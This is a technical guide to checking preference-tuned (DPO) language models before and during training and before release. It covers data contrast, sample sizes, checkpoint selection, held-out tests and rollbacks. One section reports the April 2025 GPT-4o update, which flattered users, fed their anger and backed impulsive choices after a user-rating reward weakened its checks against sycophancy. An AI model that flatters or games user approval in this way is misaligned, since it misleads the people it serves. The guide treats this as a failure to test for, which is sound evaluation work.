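*Olmo 3* checks for benchmark questions in the training data by comparing eight-token sequences, and removes training text that shares at least half of a test question's sequences. Its developers also removed chosen responses that mentioned other model makers, but left rejected responses unfiltered because they thought a wrong rejected response might provide a useful contrast. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) list "My name is ChatGPT" among the faults they found while building Olmo 3's preference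 data.

#### Quality or contrast?

Results from two sets of experiments seem to conflict on what makes a good preference pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B and used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five quality levels. On UltraFeedback, raising the chosen response from low quality to the best increased the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was always the worst. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when the chosen response was always the best and the quality of the rejected one changed.

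A further test measured the effects of quality and contrast separately. Widening the reward-score gap between chosen and rejected responses, with the chosen responses unchanged, added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Low-quality chosen responses can also weaken a model's skills. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, training with them lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. Training with even the best responses in that dataset lowered it to 72.3.

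Geng and Lambert describe a case where the contrast between chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen ones. They trained a Tülu 3 8B model, which initially scored 76.0% on GSM8K, with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and rejected responses from a 1-billion-parameter one. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 81.5%, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 70.3%. The Olmo 3 developers also found that pairs drawn mostly from strong models did no better than their older dataset (an average of 55.4 compared with 55.5). Including weak models and always rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4.

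The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* can explain both results. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y) · ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β)

When the distributions of chosen and rejected responses are almost the same, their ratio is close to one and the policy learns very little. Once they differ clearly, making the rejected responses worse may have little effect on good answers. A developer should therefore first check that the pairs differ in quality, then put most of the effort into improving the chosen responses.

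The variety of models that wrote the responses also seems to matter. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, five datasets that each used a single pair of models raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average score by a mean of 0.55 points, while an existing mixed dataset raised it by 3.18. The datasets may differ in other ways too, but counting the models takes seconds.

### During training: samples from every checkpoint

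Log metrics cost nothing extra, but most of the evidence favours measurements on text that the policy has just written.

| Check | Failure it catches | Cost | Action on failure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and rewards at the first step | Wrong reference model | None | Stop and fix the setup | Reasoning |
| Margin, accuracy and gradient norm | A run that is unstable or not learning | None | Pause and read samples | Reasoning |
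| Length, repetition and stopping on fixed prompts | Verbosity drift, loops | Up to 131,000 tokens for 256 answers | Sample again, and stop if the fault persists | Experiment |
| KL and entropy on the same answers | Movement outside the range of earlier good runs | One scoring pass per model | Judge quality at that checkpoint | Experiment |
| A short capability test | Lost skills | A few hundred answers | Return to the last good checkpoint | Experiment |

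The prompts, decoding settings and token limit should stay the same throughout the run, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in the model. An alarm based only on the log should prompt a closer look at the run, because even the better-tested alarms fire on many healthy runs.

A developer can return to a good checkpoint only if the run saved it. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Saving them every 50 steps in a 470-step run takes about 144 gigabytes, not counting any optimizer data needed to resume training. Hugging Face recommends saving often and copying checkpoints to remote storage so that a later run can't overwrite them.

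The best checkpoint can come at very different times in similar runs. In each of four *GroupDPO* runs with a supervised term in the loss, an earlier checkpoint outscored the last one (step 1,139) in mathematics. That checkpoint came at step 500 with a beta of 2, at step 600 with betas of 5 and 10, and at step 1,100 with a beta of 15.

### Before release: comparison with the starting model

| Check | Failure it catches | Cost | Action on failure | Support |
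|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of several lengths | Loops | 3,000 answers | Block release and test earlier checkpoints | Experiment |
| Share of answers that reach the token limit | Failure to stop | None beyond those answers | Block release and check endings in the data | Experiment |
| Length by type of prompt | Verbosity drift | None beyond those answers | Balance lengths and retrain | Experiment |
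| Mathematics, code, instructions and factual recall | Lost skills | About 1,000 questions per skill | Try an earlier checkpoint or lower learning rate | Experiment |
| Unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Too few refusals, or needless ones | Several hundred of each | Block release and inspect the refusal pairs | Experiment |
| Length-controlled judging | Worse answers overall | About 800 comparisons | Read the lost comparisons | Practice |
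| Conversations with people | Faults that no test covers | Hours or days of staff time | Turn the complaint into a test before deciding | Practice |

The refusal test needs its own pass mark, because a large gain on another test can hide a drop in safety. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct from 42.2% to 69.7%, but the average safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. In the 7B version, the safety score rose slightly. The refusal test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test with only unsafe ones.

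#### Decoding settings

A model that passes a check under one set of decoding settings can fail it under another. The Olmo 3 developers tested at a temperature of 0.6, sampled from the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability, and set a limit of 32,768 tokens. A product that uses a temperature of 1 would draw unlikely tokens more often, and one with a 4,000-token limit might cut off answers that those tests counted as correct.

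The release tests should use the product's temperature, sampling rule, token limit, system message and chat template. If the product runs a compressed copy of the model, the tests should also use the same numerical precision. A greedy-decoding test, which is more sensitive to repetition, can run as a second check.

### How many samples does each check need?

A model can pass a test with no failures and still have a low failure rate. If it loops in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no loops in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 answers, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so finding no loops in 300 samples rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no loops. At a million answers a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 loops daily.

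For benchmark scores, matching the answers question by question makes the test much more precise. Suppose two models each score about 80% on 1,000 questions. If the two scores were independent, chance alone could easily separate them by

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 ) = 3.5 points

But a tuned model usually gets most of the same questions right as its starting model. If only 6% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the margin shrinks to

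1.96 × √( 0.06 / 1,000 ) = 1.5 points

In this example, 60 answers change. If 38 become wrong and 22 become right, the score falls by 1.6 points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The same fall between two independent scores would be very weak evidence of a real loss. Detecting a true one-point loss four times out of five would take about 4,700 questions, even with pairing.

Comparisons scored by a judge are less precise. A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Very small tests can even rank models in the wrong order. Verma describes a case from online reinforcement learning in which a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

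A model's scores also vary between runs when it samples its answers. The Olmo 3 developers measured this across 14 models and found an average standard deviation of 0.88 points for IFEval and 0.22 for MMLU. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it can't correct for a small set of questions, such as the 30 set each year by AIME, a mathematics competition.

#### Setting the pass mark

"No significant drop" is a poor criterion for passing a model because a small test will rarely detect a real drop. With 100 questions and 6% of answers changing, the margin of error is 4.8 points, so a model that had really lost 3 points would usually pass. A better rule sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and passes the model only if the test results rule out a larger one. If that limit is 2 points and the margin of error is 1.5, the measured score may fall by at most 0.5 points.

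False failures add up across tests. With ten independent tests that each wrongly fail 5% of healthy models, about 40% of healthy models would fail at least one. A developer can repeat a failed test on fresh prompts and block the release only if the model fails again. That lowers the share of healthy models blocked to about 2.5%, but it also lets through more bad models. A serious failure, such as harmful advice, should block release the first time.

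### How published projects chose their checkpoints

The Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams all compared several runs on a set of benchmarks instead of releasing the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

Tülu 3's developers chose the data mixture with the highest average score on their development benchmarks, while also looking for strength in targeted skills. An early search over settings shows why the comparison should include the starting model, which averaged 55.7. Of nine DPO and SimPO settings, six scored lower than the starting model, one tied with it, and two scored higher. The best result, 57.3, came from one pass over the data with a per-token form of DPO. Three passes with the same settings gave 53.4.

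The best settings also depended on the data. For the 70B model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored highest on one mixture (72.7), but 2 × 10⁻⁷ was better on another (74.4 compared with 71.1). Settings that passed every check therefore need testing again when the data changes.

The Olmo 3 developers used dataset size as a form of early stopping. Scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either didn't help or did harm, while AIME scores were still rising. For the Instruct model, they also tried several limits on the length difference between responses. They picked the best checkpoint at each limit, then chose among these by comparing performance with length and by talking to the models. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of their compute while they developed the 7B recipe.

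For SmolLM3, Hugging Face varied the learning rate, beta and dataset size and compared each result with the supervised model. In reasoning mode, learning rates about a tenth of the one used for supervised training worked best, and higher ones did worse. Without reasoning, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ had the best average, but mostly because of a single coding test, and the team chose 10⁻⁶ instead. Betas below 0.1 produced a model worse than the supervised one.

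SmolLM3 also shows why tests should be written early. Its developers didn't have RULER, a long-input test on which the model's performance had dropped, until a few days before release. They later called it a mistake to start training before the tests were ready.

These accounts suggest a simple procedure for choosing a checkpoint, although no one has tested it against other rules. The developer first rejects every checkpoint that exceeds a limit on loops, refusals or lost skills, then picks the one with the best judged quality from the rest. If several are too close to separate, the one nearest the starting model is safer, because it is less likely to have changed in ways the tests don't measure.

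If a checkpoint will be trained further, its score after the next stage matters more than its current score. Geng and Lambert report that a supervised model that scored lower than another could end up much better after DPO.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on newly written responses, with rewards from several sources, so this was not simply an offline preference run. The incident is still relevant because the release process failed, and an offline run can go through the same kind of process.

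OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

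The A/B test may have missed the fault because a model that has learned to please users should do well when users rate it. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. An offline run's evaluation has the same weakness as the A/B test if the judge that labelled the preference pairs, or a similar one, is also used to measure the final win rate.

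Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes offer an optional early test phase to users
- explain known limitations when it announces an update.

Its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised more ways for users to give feedback before deployment.

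A simple automated test for this fault is to ask the model factual questions, have a scripted user insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. Comparing that count with the starting model's would show whether tuning made the problem worse. The test would not cover emotional flattery, because testing for that needs longer conversations.

### Preparing a rollback

OpenAI completed the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system message to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, and it finished about 24 hours later.

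A quick rollback requires the old weights, chat template, system message and decoding settings to be ready as one working package. Restoring only the weights could pair an old model with instructions written for the new one. Developers should also decide in advance who can order a rollback and which measurements will trigger one, such as the share of answers that reach the token limit. Releasing to a small share of users first limits the damage from faults the tests missed.

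After a rollback, repeating the same run will probably produce the same fault, so the developer first needs to find and fix its cause in the data or settings.

### When the checks become the target

Each time a developer uses a test to choose between models, the test's scores become a less reliable estimate of quality. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and answer the same 1,000 questions, with 6% of answers differing between any two. The highest-scoring one will beat their average by about 0.8 points by chance. With hundreds of runs, this margin grows, and the developer may also begin choosing data that suits the test.

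The usual protection is a second set of tests that plays no part in development choices. The Olmo 3 developers used IFEval during development and held out IFBench, another test of following precise instructions. For the 32B Instruct model, DPO moved IFEval from 87.7 to 87.3 but raised IFBench from 29.7 to 36.3, so IFEval alone would not have shown the improvement. Hugging Face used one version of the coding test LiveCodeBench during development and a newer one for the final release. It also used GSMPlus, which alters GSM8K problems to check whether a model can still solve them.

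An automated score can also improve while users see more of the fault it is supposed to measure. Geng and Lambert describe models that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in conversation, which they traced to length bias.

The developer should not open the final test set until they have picked one candidate. If that candidate fails and the developer uses the results to fix it, those questions become development data, and the next candidate must be tested on new ones. Writing several thousand questions at the start and opening them in batches makes this practical.
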